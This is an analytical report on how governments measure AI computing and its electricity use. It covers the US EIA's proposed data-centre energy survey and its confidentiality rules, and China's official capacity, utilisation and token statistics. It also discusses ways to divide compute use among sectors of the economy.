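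In EIA's reply (2026), dated 9 April, Abbey committed the agency to part of this. He described the pilots as a necessary step towards "a nationwide mandatory survey". A second round would cover at least three more states, and he expected EIA to finish both rounds by 30 September. The pilots had to be voluntary because EIA was running them under a general approval for testing questionnaires, which does not let it require answers. Their results would not count as official statistics, though EIA could use them in research papers. To save respondents' time, EIA gave each site only some of the questions, so the pilots are better for learning which questions operators can answer than for estimating total electricity use. In late November, Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

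On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed the national version in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, would cover every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. It would run in 2027 and collect figures for 2026. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year, with each response taking 8.7 hours and costing about $830, for a total of 12,200 hours and about $1.16 million. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

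EIA's 1 MW threshold is low. It is enough to power about 700 H100-class accelerators, at 1.4 kW for each accelerator and its share of the server. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have applied from roughly 50,000 or 100,000 accelerators, depending on numerical precision. EIA's survey would therefore cover many firms that have never appeared in a list of large AI clusters, and many that do no AI work. The European Union's database has an even lower threshold of 500 kW.

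For EIA, a facility can be a building, or a clearly separate part of one, that houses computing equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a facility, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Counting such a campus as one facility may help explain why EIA expects only 1,400 responses, when TechRadar reports general estimates of about 5,000 US data centres. Many of the rest are probably smaller than 1 MW.

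### Whether companies would have to answer

EIA did not say in its November notice whether answers would be compulsory, according to Voltgrid News. Abbey's April letter suggests that they would be, and the 1974 Act gives EIA the power to compel them. The passage the senators quoted obliges anyone operating facilities engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" to provide the information the administrator requires. It sets no threshold for "major". A 1 MW load running all year uses about 8.8 gigawatt-hours, as much as some 850 homes, so a small operator might dispute that its consumption is major, but a hyperscaler could hardly do so.

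There is also reason for doubt, because EIA places the new survey within its statistics on commercial buildings. Owners have traditionally taken part in its commercial buildings survey voluntarily, whereas its survey of manufacturers is compulsory.

Whether a survey is mandatory matters more for data centres than for most industries because a few companies use so much of the electricity. When some shops ignore a survey, statisticians can give more weight to similar shops that replied. But if a company with a fifth of the industry's consumption declines to answer, there is no similar company to stand in for it, and EIA would have to go back to modelling. A voluntary survey could get a 90% response rate and still miss a large part of the industry's consumption.

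Before EIA can send out the form, it needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law meant to limit the burden of federal questionnaires. An agency first publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then submits the revised plan to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, and publishes a second notice that opens another 30 days of comments. If OMB approves, it issues a control number. The government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that lacks a valid number, so EIA could not use the 1974 Act to enforce an unapproved form.

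EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* opened the first round of comments on its proposed annual survey of manufacturers, and a second notice from EIA (2026) followed about three months later, in May. At the same pace, the second notice for Form EIA-872 would appear around the end of February 2027. EIA would then be unlikely to send out questionnaires before the spring, and it would need more time to check the answers before publishing a total for 2026.

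### What the confidentiality pledge forbids

EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) and to publish only aggregates. An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge promises to use it only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups without identifying their members. It may not disclose an identifiable answer for any other purpose unless the respondent consents. An official who knowingly breaks the pledge can face up to five years in prison.

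The purposes the law forbids include regulation, law enforcement, court cases and disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission, could not use a company's answer to decide what that company should pay. The Environmental Protection Agency could not use it to check a permit, and other officials in the Department of Energy could not demand it for a similar purpose. All of them could use the published totals. When EIA collects data without the pledge, however, the 1974 Act obliges it to share company data with other federal agencies that request them for official use.

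The confidentiality pledge conflicts with part of what the senators wanted. In March 2026 seven technology companies promised the White House that they would pay for the new power supplies their data centres needed, and the senators saw compulsory reporting as a way to hold them to that promise. EIA could publish a national total that showed whether the industry's consumption had risen, but it could not use answers collected under the pledge to tell Congress that a particular company had broken its promise.

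A bill in the House of Representatives would deal with that by creating a separate reporting duty. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 would require operators of AI sites above 50 MW to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information, and could fine operators who were more than six months late. The bill was still in committee in late November.

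There is a good case for keeping the two kinds of report separate, even though it means more forms for the largest companies. An operator that expects its answers to affect its tariffs or permits has a reason to distort them, and statisticians have few ways to detect this. Companies also value secrecy for its own sake. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six of more than 400 projects in Texas had agreed by early December to let the grid operator publish their survey answers.

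Outside researchers can apply for access to EIA's confidential data through a portal that federal statistical agencies share, and EIA has set out the security conditions that approved researchers must meet. Like EIA, they may use the data only for statistical work. A researcher could, for instance, test Berkeley's assumptions about server power against data from real sites and publish the average error. But because a few companies dominate the industry, some totals would reveal a single firm's data, and both EIA and the researchers would have to withhold them.

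### The new law on utility returns

While EIA was preparing its own survey, Congress addressed the gap in Form EIA-861. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a large bill mainly about permits for energy projects and other infrastructure, requires EIA to revise the form to cover computing sites, 商傳媒 reports. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). The House followed on 1 December, and the president signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

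The September version of the bill defined a data centre for this purpose as a customer, or a group of customers at one location, whose primary purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. It excluded equipment that is ancillary to another business, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). The Senate changed some data centre provisions before the vote, so the final definition may differ.

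If it does not, the two forms will measure overlapping but different things.

| | Form EIA-872, as proposed | Form EIA-861, with data centres added |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Data centre operators | Utilities |
| Which sites | 1 MW or more of IT design capacity | Customers whose main purpose is computing |
| Server rooms in other buildings | Yes, if clearly separate and large enough | Probably not |
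| Electricity generated on site | Probably, since EIA asked about it in the pilots | No |
| Split between computing and cooling | Possible, if EIA asks for PUE | No |
| Individual answers | Confidential | EIA now publishes each utility's sales |

A large hospital's server room could therefore appear in the operators' total but not the utilities'. Such rooms matter enough for EIA to model them separately. In *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock*, EIA (2026) projects that server consumption will also grow in other commercial buildings, though by less than in standalone data centres. On-site generation will probably cause a bigger difference between the two totals, because a campus with its own gas turbines may buy little from the grid and a utility can report only what it sells.

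These differences make the forms useful as checks on each other. If operators in a state reported 30 TWh and utilities reported 22 TWh, EIA could ask how much of the 8 TWh gap came from turbines and how much from sites that one form left out. EIA currently has neither figure, so it can't make this comparison.

The revised utility form also raises a confidentiality problem, because EIA publishes Form EIA-861 data for each utility by name. A rural electricity cooperative may serve only one data centre, in which case publishing its data centre sales would reveal how much electricity that customer bought. EIA will have to decide whether to keep such figures confidential or publish them only as state totals.

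### One meter for every kind of work

Even complete electricity figures would leave out much of what policymakers need to know about AI, because a meter reading does not show whether the electricity was used to train a model, answer a chatbot's users or process a company's payroll.

Hourly data could help a little in distinguishing training from serving customers. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips at high power for weeks, while customer requests rise and fall with the time of day, so the hourly pattern might show which of the two a site was doing if it did only one. But idle accelerators are expensive, so operators have good reason to fill quiet hours with other jobs, and a site that did this would have fairly flat electricity use whatever its mix of work.

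Kilowatt-hours are also no easier than megawatts to convert into computing. Suppose EIA learned that the country's accelerators had used 50 TWh in a year, excluding cooling. If they were all GB200s averaging 40% of their peak speed, they would have performed about 9 × 10^28 operations. If they were all H100s averaging 20% but drawing nearly as much power as they do when busier, they would have performed only about 2.6 × 10^28, less than a third as many. Chips can draw that much power at low speeds when they spend time waiting for data.

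Chip counts would narrow that range. EIA could still ask for them on Form EIA-872, since it included "server metrics" in its pilots and its November notice did not list the form's questions.

### Should the survey ask about workloads?

The senators' request would extend the survey by separating the electricity used by AI servers from that used for general cloud computing. This would help grid planners because the two kinds of computing have grown at very different rates, so a forecast that applies one growth rate to the total will become inaccurate as the mix changes. At present the split is estimated using models. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that servers with AI accelerators used more than 40 TWh in 2023, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017, but no survey exists to check that estimate.

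How well operators could answer depends on whether EIA asks about their servers or about the computing tasks those servers run. A company that owns its servers knows which ones contain accelerators and can usually measure or calculate their electricity use. If "AI servers" means servers with accelerators, an auditor could count them. This definition is imperfect, because accelerators also run scientific simulations and graphics, and some AI models run on ordinary processors. Still, two firms with the same equipment would give roughly the same answer.

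Survey questions about what the computing is used for are harder to answer. A colocation operator can measure how much electricity each tenant draws but may not know what the tenant is doing with it. A cloud company that rents out accelerators by the hour often knows little more, and many customers pay for that privacy. Operators that run their own models on their own hardware could answer best, so the figures would be most reliable for a handful of companies and mostly guesswork for the rest.

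Training and inference are also difficult to separate in principle. Developers now train models partly by having them produce large numbers of answers and then rewarding the good ones. Producing those answers is inference, but its purpose is training. One company might report the electricity as training and another as inference, and EIA would add their inconsistent figures together. Firms would also guard this split more closely than most of their figures, because rivals could infer from a sudden rise in training that a new model was on the way. EIA would have to keep individual answers confidential under CIPSEA, and with so few large developers, it might therefore be unable to publish the national split at all.

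It therefore seems worth asking in the first survey how much electricity servers with accelerators used, and how many accelerators of each model there were. At colocation sites, EIA could have the operator name its largest tenants and send them that part of the form. The longer form would take more than the average of 8.7 hours EIA has allowed, but most of the extra time would fall on companies with large AI operations. Asking respondents to separate training from inference would first require a shared definition, which EIA could test with a few developers who run their own models before putting the question to 1,400 respondents.

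## Measuring use through tokens and utilisation rates

If EIA's survey goes ahead, the United States will learn once a year how much electricity its data centres use. China already publishes official figures that measure computing more directly: the capacity of its AI chips, a utilisation rate, and the number of tokens that its AI services process each day. Most of these figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms and data centres, and the National Data Administration, which is building a national computing network. The two bodies' figures cover some of the same things but don't match, and officials have said little in public about how they calculate them.

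### Two capacity totals for June 2026

The industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). Hu Jianbo, who directs the data administration's National Institute of Data Development, gave a figure of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date in a speech reported by Internet Info Agency (2026). The figures differ by 215 EFLOPS, which is about 10% of the ministry's total and equivalent to some 215,000 H100s.

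Number format probably explains little of the 10% gap, because counting at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision would roughly double a total. The data administration labelled its end-of-July total of 2.45 million PFLOPS as 16-bit, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026). The ministry gave no format in July. A small gap could still result if some data centres sent the ministry speeds at a different precision from the rest.

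A difference in scope is a more likely cause. One body might include university supercomputers or companies' private clusters that the other leaves out. The two may also treat new machines differently. In 2025 the ministry described the 10.85 million racks in its data centre count as "in use", according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). If it counts AI chips the same way, it would leave out chips that have arrived but are not yet running, which would be consistent with its total being the lower of the two.

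If the ministry registered new machines two months later than the data administration did, that delay would account for nearly the whole gap between their totals. The ministry's total stood at 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), so it grew by about 100 EFLOPS a month in the second quarter.

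The official totals are at least about the right size. The data administration counted 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates of worldwide chip sales, combined with its customs-based estimate that about 10% of AI compute ended up in China, give a total of 1.6 to 2 million PFLOPS.

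Both bodies are replacing periodic reports with automatic monitoring. The ministry runs its system through the China Computing Platform website, according to China Electronics News (2026). When Global Times described the data administration's trial platform, it monitored 1,129 facilities and could direct work to 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7% of the capacity at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026, the platform covered 1.45 million of the 2.45 million PFLOPS in the national total. The remaining million must have been counted another way, presumably through reports from companies or local governments.

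### What the 71.4% measures

The ministry announced a utilisation rate of 71.4% at the July press conference where it gave its capacity figure. CCTV News' English version calls this the "overall rack utilization rate" of computing facilities. A Korean article, Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), calls it an operating rate, which suggests that it measures machines in operation.

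The English wording is more specific and fits usual industry usage. Data centre operators normally count a rack as used once it holds equipment, even if that equipment is idle. The rate also covers all kinds of computing facilities. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, and many of them hold ordinary servers for websites, payments or storage.

The 71.4% rate shows how much space is left in existing data centres, which can help an official decide whether a province needs another one. It doesn't show how busy the country's accelerators are, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by 2,185 EFLOPS and conclude that 1,560 EFLOPS of AI computing was in use. Measuring accelerator use requires data from the machines inside the racks.

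### What a computing centre reports in Xiamen

Xiamen, a port city in south-east China, has published a technical specification for collecting data from computing centres. The interface document for the city's computing platform (November 2025) lists the data that each centre should send every day, in encrypted form, from its own software to the city's. The platform exists mainly to match customers with spare capacity, but the same data could be used for statistics.

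| What the centre sends | Detail |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | Brand, model, server and peak speed of every card |
| Customers | Name, registration number and industry |
| Compute per customer | PFLOPS rented that day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Sales | PFLOPS sold and PFLOPS left, number of customers |
| GPU usage rate (使用率) | Share of the centre's GPU capacity that customers have rented |
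| GPU utilisation rate (利用率) | A percentage for each customer for each hour of the day |
| Contracts | Value, dates and purpose, with the documents attached |

The two rates near the bottom have almost the same name in Chinese, and a translator could reasonably translate both as "utilisation". The document defines only the first, the usage rate, which is the share of a centre's compute that is rented out. If a centre has 100 PFLOPS and rents out 50, its usage rate is 50%, even if the customers never run a job. "Compute used" per customer likewise means compute rented.

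The hourly rate is more informative but has no agreed formula. Standard monitoring software usually reports the share of time a GPU was running anything, so a GPU that spends most of an hour waiting for data can still show 100% utilisation.

Suppose a centre has 100 PFLOPS of chips, keeps 90 switched on and rents out 50. The rented chips run jobs 60% of the time, and while running they do arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. Utilisation is 90% if it means the share of chips switched on, 50% if it means the share rented, 30% if it means the share running a job, and 12% if it means the arithmetic done as a share of the centre's peak. In Xiamen's system this centre would show a usage rate of 50% and an hourly rate of about 60%, because the hourly rate covers only rented chips.

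A company looking for spare chips needs the rental rate, since it cannot use chips that somebody else has already rented. A grid operator needs the share of chips that are powered on, because an idle accelerator still draws some electricity. Working out how much computing a country did requires the arithmetic rate, which Xiamen does not collect.

The city could estimate compute use fairly closely by multiplying each customer's rented PFLOPS by the hourly utilisation rate and adding the results. A mix of chips would make the estimate less precise, because the rate is a single figure per customer. If a firm rents both Huawei and Nvidia cards, officials cannot see which are idle. They also cannot check the rate against electricity use, because the specification has no field for electricity.

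Capacity figures may also be inconsistent between centres. For each card, a centre enters one peak speed, or the highest value if the card has a range, but is not asked for the precision. One centre could therefore enter a card's 16-bit speed and another the 8-bit speed of the same model. Officials could correct this afterwards, because they also receive the model name and can look up the speed.

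The design suits centres that rent out their chips. A company that runs its own models on its own hardware has no customers to list or contracts to upload, and it could report its rental rate as either zero or 100%.

### From 100 billion tokens a day to 500 trillion

Token counts measure activity in the services people use rather than in the machines. The usual Chinese measure is the average number of tokens that AI models process in a day. Most of the figures in this series come from a speech that Liu Liehong, head of the data administration, gave at a forum in Beijing in March 2026. Zhang (2026), reporting the speech for the news service ECNS, noted that no independent data were available to verify them. Tang (2026) adds Liu's figure for the start of 2025.

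| Date | Tokens a day | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| Start of 2025 | Over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | CCTV Finance, which named no issuing body |

The last figure comes from an August report by the state broadcaster, CCTV, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. Some officials continued to use the older figure of 140 trillion. Wei Liang, deputy head of a state research academy, cited it in July, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), and Hu cited it in late August. Both gave it as the figure for March, so they did not contradict CCTV.

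A much higher number has some official support. In mid-July an official of the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) told reporters that daily token calls had reached "several hundred trillion" (数百万亿), which fits 500 trillion and would be an odd way to describe 140 trillion. The bureau gave no exact value. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) shows that CCTV Finance was still presenting "over 500 trillion" as the latest figure in November.

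None of these accounts lists the firms behind the totals for any date, so it is unclear whether the last jump reflects a change in coverage. The growth rates do not settle the question. Tokens grew 1.4-fold between December and March, then about 3.6-fold between March and June. At the earlier pace, the June figure would have been about 196 trillion. But a hundredfold rise during 2025 works out at about 3.2-fold a quarter, so growth in the second quarter of 2026 was in line with the year before.

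AI agents are also a plausible cause of real growth. They search for information, re-read long documents, use other software and check the results, so one instruction can consume far more tokens than a chat. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives this as a cause of rising demand for computing.

But the ministry's total for hardware capacity rose by only 16% in the second quarter, so tokens per unit of capacity must have roughly tripled in three months. Better software can explain part of this increase. Yicai describes a system called Mooncake, which uses one group of chips to process users' questions and another to generate the answers. It handles 75% more requests on the same hardware, which is still well short of a tripling. Busier chips, smaller models and more repeated text could explain the rest, as could more firms reporting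 their figures.

Electricity use is growing even more slowly. China's internet data services used over 60 TWh between the start of 2026 and a count published in mid-September, over 40% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Caijing's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). The sector includes a lot of ordinary hosting, which can hide faster growth in AI, so the figure does not rule out a 3.6-fold rise in tokens.

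The data administration could show how much use grew between March and June by publishing both figures for the same set of firms. Statistical offices routinely do this when they enlarge a survey. Until the administration does so, the June figure is better treated as a new baseline than as a measure of growth.

The administration's own figures for 2025 raise a similar doubt. Its survey of national data resources found that the country used about 21.1 quadrillion tokens that year, or an average of 58 trillion a day, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). If daily use had climbed from 1 trillion to 100 trillion at a steady percentage rate, the year's total would have been about 7.8 quadrillion. Even a straight-line rise would give 18.4 quadrillion. Either most of the growth came early in the year, or the survey covered more than the daily series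 does. The second explanation is quite likely, because Xinhua describes the daily figures as separate data.

### What goes into a token total

The official count appears to include all model input and output. Huanqiu's *词元消耗量成AI产业发展"晴雨表" 新型商业逻辑正加速演进* mentions users' words, generated text and recognised images. Even the same text can produce different numbers of tokens, because models divide it differently. A Chinese character is usually one or two tokens and an English word about one, according to People's Daily (2026).

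Even experts can get the conversion from tokens to words wrong. A member of the data administration's advisory committee told Huanqiu that 140 trillion tokens equalled 1,000 trillion Chinese words. At one or two tokens per character, 140 trillion tokens would be at most 140 trillion characters, and fewer words.

People never read most of this text. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, so 500 trillion tokens a day would be about 830,000 per user, as much text as several long novels. Businesses and automated agents must account for most of the total.

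Resale could inflate the count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), describes firms that build no models but resell access to other companies' models by the token. If both the reseller and the company running the model reported the same request, it would be counted twice. A questionnaire in Peking University's *中国词元经济优秀实践案例* (2026) guards against this by asking organisations whether they produce, distribute or consume tokens, and whether their figure is for output or for calls. A national count could make the same distinction and include only the producers' figures.

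A token count based on cloud companies would also miss the use of a bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, because the bank sends those companies no requests. Foreign trade complicates the total too, since a Chinese firm may serve customers abroad and American servers can run Chinese open models. Xinhua reports that by late July 2026, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones for 13 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. That ranking groups tokens by the model's nationality and doesn't show where the chips are.

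### The totals companies publish

Governments elsewhere can start with the token totals that some companies announce. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. In the same month, OpenAI said that customers' programs were sending 6 billion tokens a minute through its developer interface, or about 8.6 trillion a day.

Google's and OpenAI's token totals covered different services, so the fivefold difference between them does not mean that Google did five times as much AI work. Google's total covered all its products, including AI features in services such as search, for which nobody buys tokens. OpenAI's left out ChatGPT, which already had more than 800 million weekly users. China's total of 100 trillion for the end of 2025 was more than twice Google's, but it covered an unknown number of firms.

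Companies also choose which comparisons to publish. TechNode reports that, according to Tencent, its Hunyuan 3 model recorded 68 times more token calls in its first week than Hunyuan 2, but the ratio cannot be used in a national total without a starting figure. In *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标*, an analysis for the consultancy Gartner, Sun (2026) warns that vendors increasingly present token consumption as a sign of market leadership, although it is a poor guide to business value or efficiency. An agent that needlessly reads the same file fifty times raises its maker's token total.

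A statistical office could still use company announcements to check its national total. If one firm's published figure exceeded that total or came suspiciously close to it, the office would know its coverage was too narrow.

### From tokens to computing

A token total can be turned into an estimate of computing with one rule of thumb. A model contains billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and many large models use only some of them for any one token. For each of these active parameters the chip does about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Suppose the average model in China has 30 billion active parameters. The June figure then gives

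500 × 10^12 tokens × 2 × 30 × 10^9 FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s,

or about 350 EFLOPS, averaged over the day. That is 16% of the ministry's 2,185 EFLOPS. The same sum for March, with 140 trillion tokens and 1,882 EFLOPS, gives 5%.

The 30 billion is an assumption, and it matters a great deal, as do several others.

| Assumptions | Capacity needed | Share of 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
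| 30 billion active parameters, no stored results, chips at peak speed | 347 EFLOPS | 16% |
| As above, but 10 billion active parameters | 116 EFLOPS | 5% |
| As above, but 100 billion active parameters | 1,157 EFLOPS | 53% |
| 30 billion, with 80% of tokens read from stored results | 69 EFLOPS | 3% |
| 30 billion, with chips at 25% of peak speed | 1,389 EFLOPS | 64% |
| 30 billion, with both of these changes | 278 EFLOPS | 13% |

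Stored results matter because much of the text is repeated. When an agent sends the same long document with each new request, the service can cache the calculations from the first reading and reuse them. The repeated text still adds to the customer's token count each time, but the chips do almost no new arithmetic for it. If agents caused much of the growth between March and June, computing probably grew much less than the token count.

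Chips run below their peak speed when a model writes an answer. The model produces one token at a time, and at each step the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units waiting. Reading a question is faster because the chip can process many tokens at once. Very long texts need more arithmetic than the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token allows for, because the model has to relate each token to those before it.

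In its report, the academy puts training at more than 70% of current demand for AI computing and expects inference to reach 70% in future. A footnote to that passage cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that inference would already make up 72.6% of China's AI computing in 2025.

If inference had only 30% of the ministry's capacity figure, or about 660 EFLOPS, its chips would have to average 53% of peak speed day and night to do 350 EFLOPS of work. That is hard to believe, given how slowly chips generate answers and how much demand falls overnight. With 72.6% of the capacity, they would need to average only 22%, which is much more plausible. So either inference already takes well over 30%, or the average token needs less computing than the starting case assumes. Some of the work may also happen in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent.

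For these reasons, the 16% should not go into a table as China's utilisation rate. It could be consistent with chips that are nearly all busy or with chips that are mostly idle. The calculation is more useful for identifying combinations of official figures that cannot all be true.

A government could narrow the range a good deal by asking each company that runs models to report tokens by model, split into new input, cached input and output, along with each model's number of active parameters. Many providers charge different prices for the three types of token, so their billing systems already record the split. For training, officials would need a record of how many chips ran and for how long. Xiamen's hourly data could supply such a record if the city extended it to companies that use their own hardware.

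## Dividing compute use among sectors of the economy

Token counts and utilisation rates measure how much work a country's computers do, but not who the work is for. A health ministry may want to know how much computing hospitals rely on, and a finance ministry how much banks rely on.

A data centre's electricity meter cannot show how much compute each sector uses, because one server may be working for several industries at once. A chip that runs a language model usually processes many customers' requests together because that is cheaper. In the same second it might summarise a patient's notes for a hospital, check a contract for a bank and translate subtitles for a film studio, and the meter combines the electricity used for all three in one reading. In Great Britain, officials matched electricity meters to the data centres that serve outside customers and found that these sites used 4.5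 TWh in 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The officials know which buildings used the electricity, but they would need customer records from the companies inside to learn who it was used for.

### A request from a hospital

Suppose a doctor records a consultation and a program writes it up for the patient's file. The hospital buys the program from a specialist software firm. The firm has no AI model of its own, so the program sends the transcript to a model provider, a company that sells access to a large language model. The model provider runs the model on accelerators rented from a cloud company, which may lease its building from a property company.

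Each company has a record of the transaction, but only of its own side of it.

| Record | Customer on the record | Sector that would get the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | Cloud company or property company | Data processing or real estate |
| Cloud company's bill | Model provider | Information |
| Model provider's bill | Software firm | Information |
| Software firm's invoice | Hospital | Health care |
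| Hospital's answer to a survey on AI | None | Health care, with no quantity |

Only the last two records are linked to health care, and neither includes the amount of computing used. The software firm knows how many tokens it bought, but probably not which chips produced them or for how long.

Adding up the payments doesn't work either, because it counts some of the money more than once. If the hospital pays the software firm $1.00 for the note, and the firm pays the model provider 20 cents of that, and the provider pays the cloud company 10 cents, the payments total $1.30. The hospital spent only $1.00, and the rented compute cost 10 cents.

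A great deal of compute passes through a few companies in the middle of these chains. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A table based on cloud companies' bills would assign the rented part of that spending to the information sector, although Anthropic sells its models to businesses in many sectors.

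Compute used to train an AI model belongs in the developer's sector, because training takes place before the model has any customers and nobody can work out what part of it was for hospitals, for example. The national accounts treat an AI model as software in which its owner invests, much as a manufacturer invests in a factory. A sector table could likewise assign training to the developer's sector and only inference to the sector of the final customer.

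### Asking the users

Statistical offices can ask users of compute, such as hospitals, directly. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% of businesses nationally said they had, compared with 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of November, the figure was 25.3% for health care and social assistance and 25.0% for all businesses, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

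These figures are counts of users, so a hospital where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a hospital that transcribes every consultation. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small business owners who had been through its training programme, 73% of those using AI had free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds of executives surveyed in four countries used AI regularly, but that their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. A few heavy users could therefore account for most of the compute. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, suggests that a handful of activities such as software engineering might generate enough tokens to justify the industry's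 investment, and says that the price and quantity of tokens bought by end users still need research.

The percentages depend heavily on how statisticians weight the answers, even when they are used only to count users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. The figure was 32% when it weighted firms by number of employees. Allen compares three surveys from the same period, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI of any kind.

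The wording of the survey question can also change how sectors compare. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. According to Allen, the reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, in manufacturing and by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services. Those figures imply a rise from about 4.7% to 12.2% in manufacturing and from about 22.6% to 33.2% in professional services. Professional firms went from being nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times as likely. Some of the increase may be real growth, but the two series are only a few months apart.

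The question changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. In the first survey with the new wording, the rate in health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, while the national rate barely changed. But the health care rate had risen by almost as much two weeks earlier, so the drop may be noise.

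The European Union's annual business survey leaves out finance and health care, so it would cover a film studio but not a bank or a hospital. In 2025, national statistical offices sampled 157,000 of the EU's 1.53 million enterprises with at least ten workers, according to Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office. About 20% used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

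Eurostat does ask enterprises about cloud services, which is closer to asking about compute. In 2025, 52.7% of EU enterprises paid for cloud services, according to EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* (2026). Of these, 85.2% used them for e-mail and 28.2% for computing power to run their own software, so about 15% of all enterprises rented computing power. Some countries break the answers down further. According to Ireland's statistical office, the CSO, 15.0% of Irish firms in selected services, 13.1% of manufacturers and 7.7% of construction firms used the cloud as a platform for developing or running applications. But Eurostat publishes these results as percentages of firms, which can't be converted into amounts of computing.

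A survey could instead ask how much money firms spend. The Census Bureau was planning to drop a question about software spending from the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, its main yearly survey of businesses. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (October 2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked the bureau to keep the question and add another on total AI spending, including subscriptions, cloud computing and models that firms build themselves. It also suggested a trial question on usage-based fees for outside models.

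The hospital could easily answer zero to that last question, because the software firm pays those fees. It would have more trouble reporting total AI spending, since it pays one price for a program that also handles appointments and billing. The foundation acknowledged that AI would become harder to distinguish from other software as suppliers built it into existing products.

The OECD has tried estimating AI spending where no survey covers it. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) takes official totals for spending on items such as equipment and software and multiplies each by an assumed AI share, based on patents, university courses and workforce statistics. It estimates AI investment in the EU in 2023 at €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. These shares may be reasonable for a whole country,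 but they would be a poor basis for dividing compute among sectors, because hospitals, for example, can use a lot of AI without patenting any.

### Matching cloud bills to industry codes

Cloud companies have the quantities that surveys lack, because they bill customers according to which machines they rented and for how many hours. If they also hold a customer's tax or company number, a statistical office could look it up in its business register, the official list of firms and their industries, and add up the hours for each industry. The UK's register draws on tax and company records. Computing centres in Xiamen are supposed to report their customers' industries, so this is technically feasible. No national statistical office appears to publish figures produced this way.

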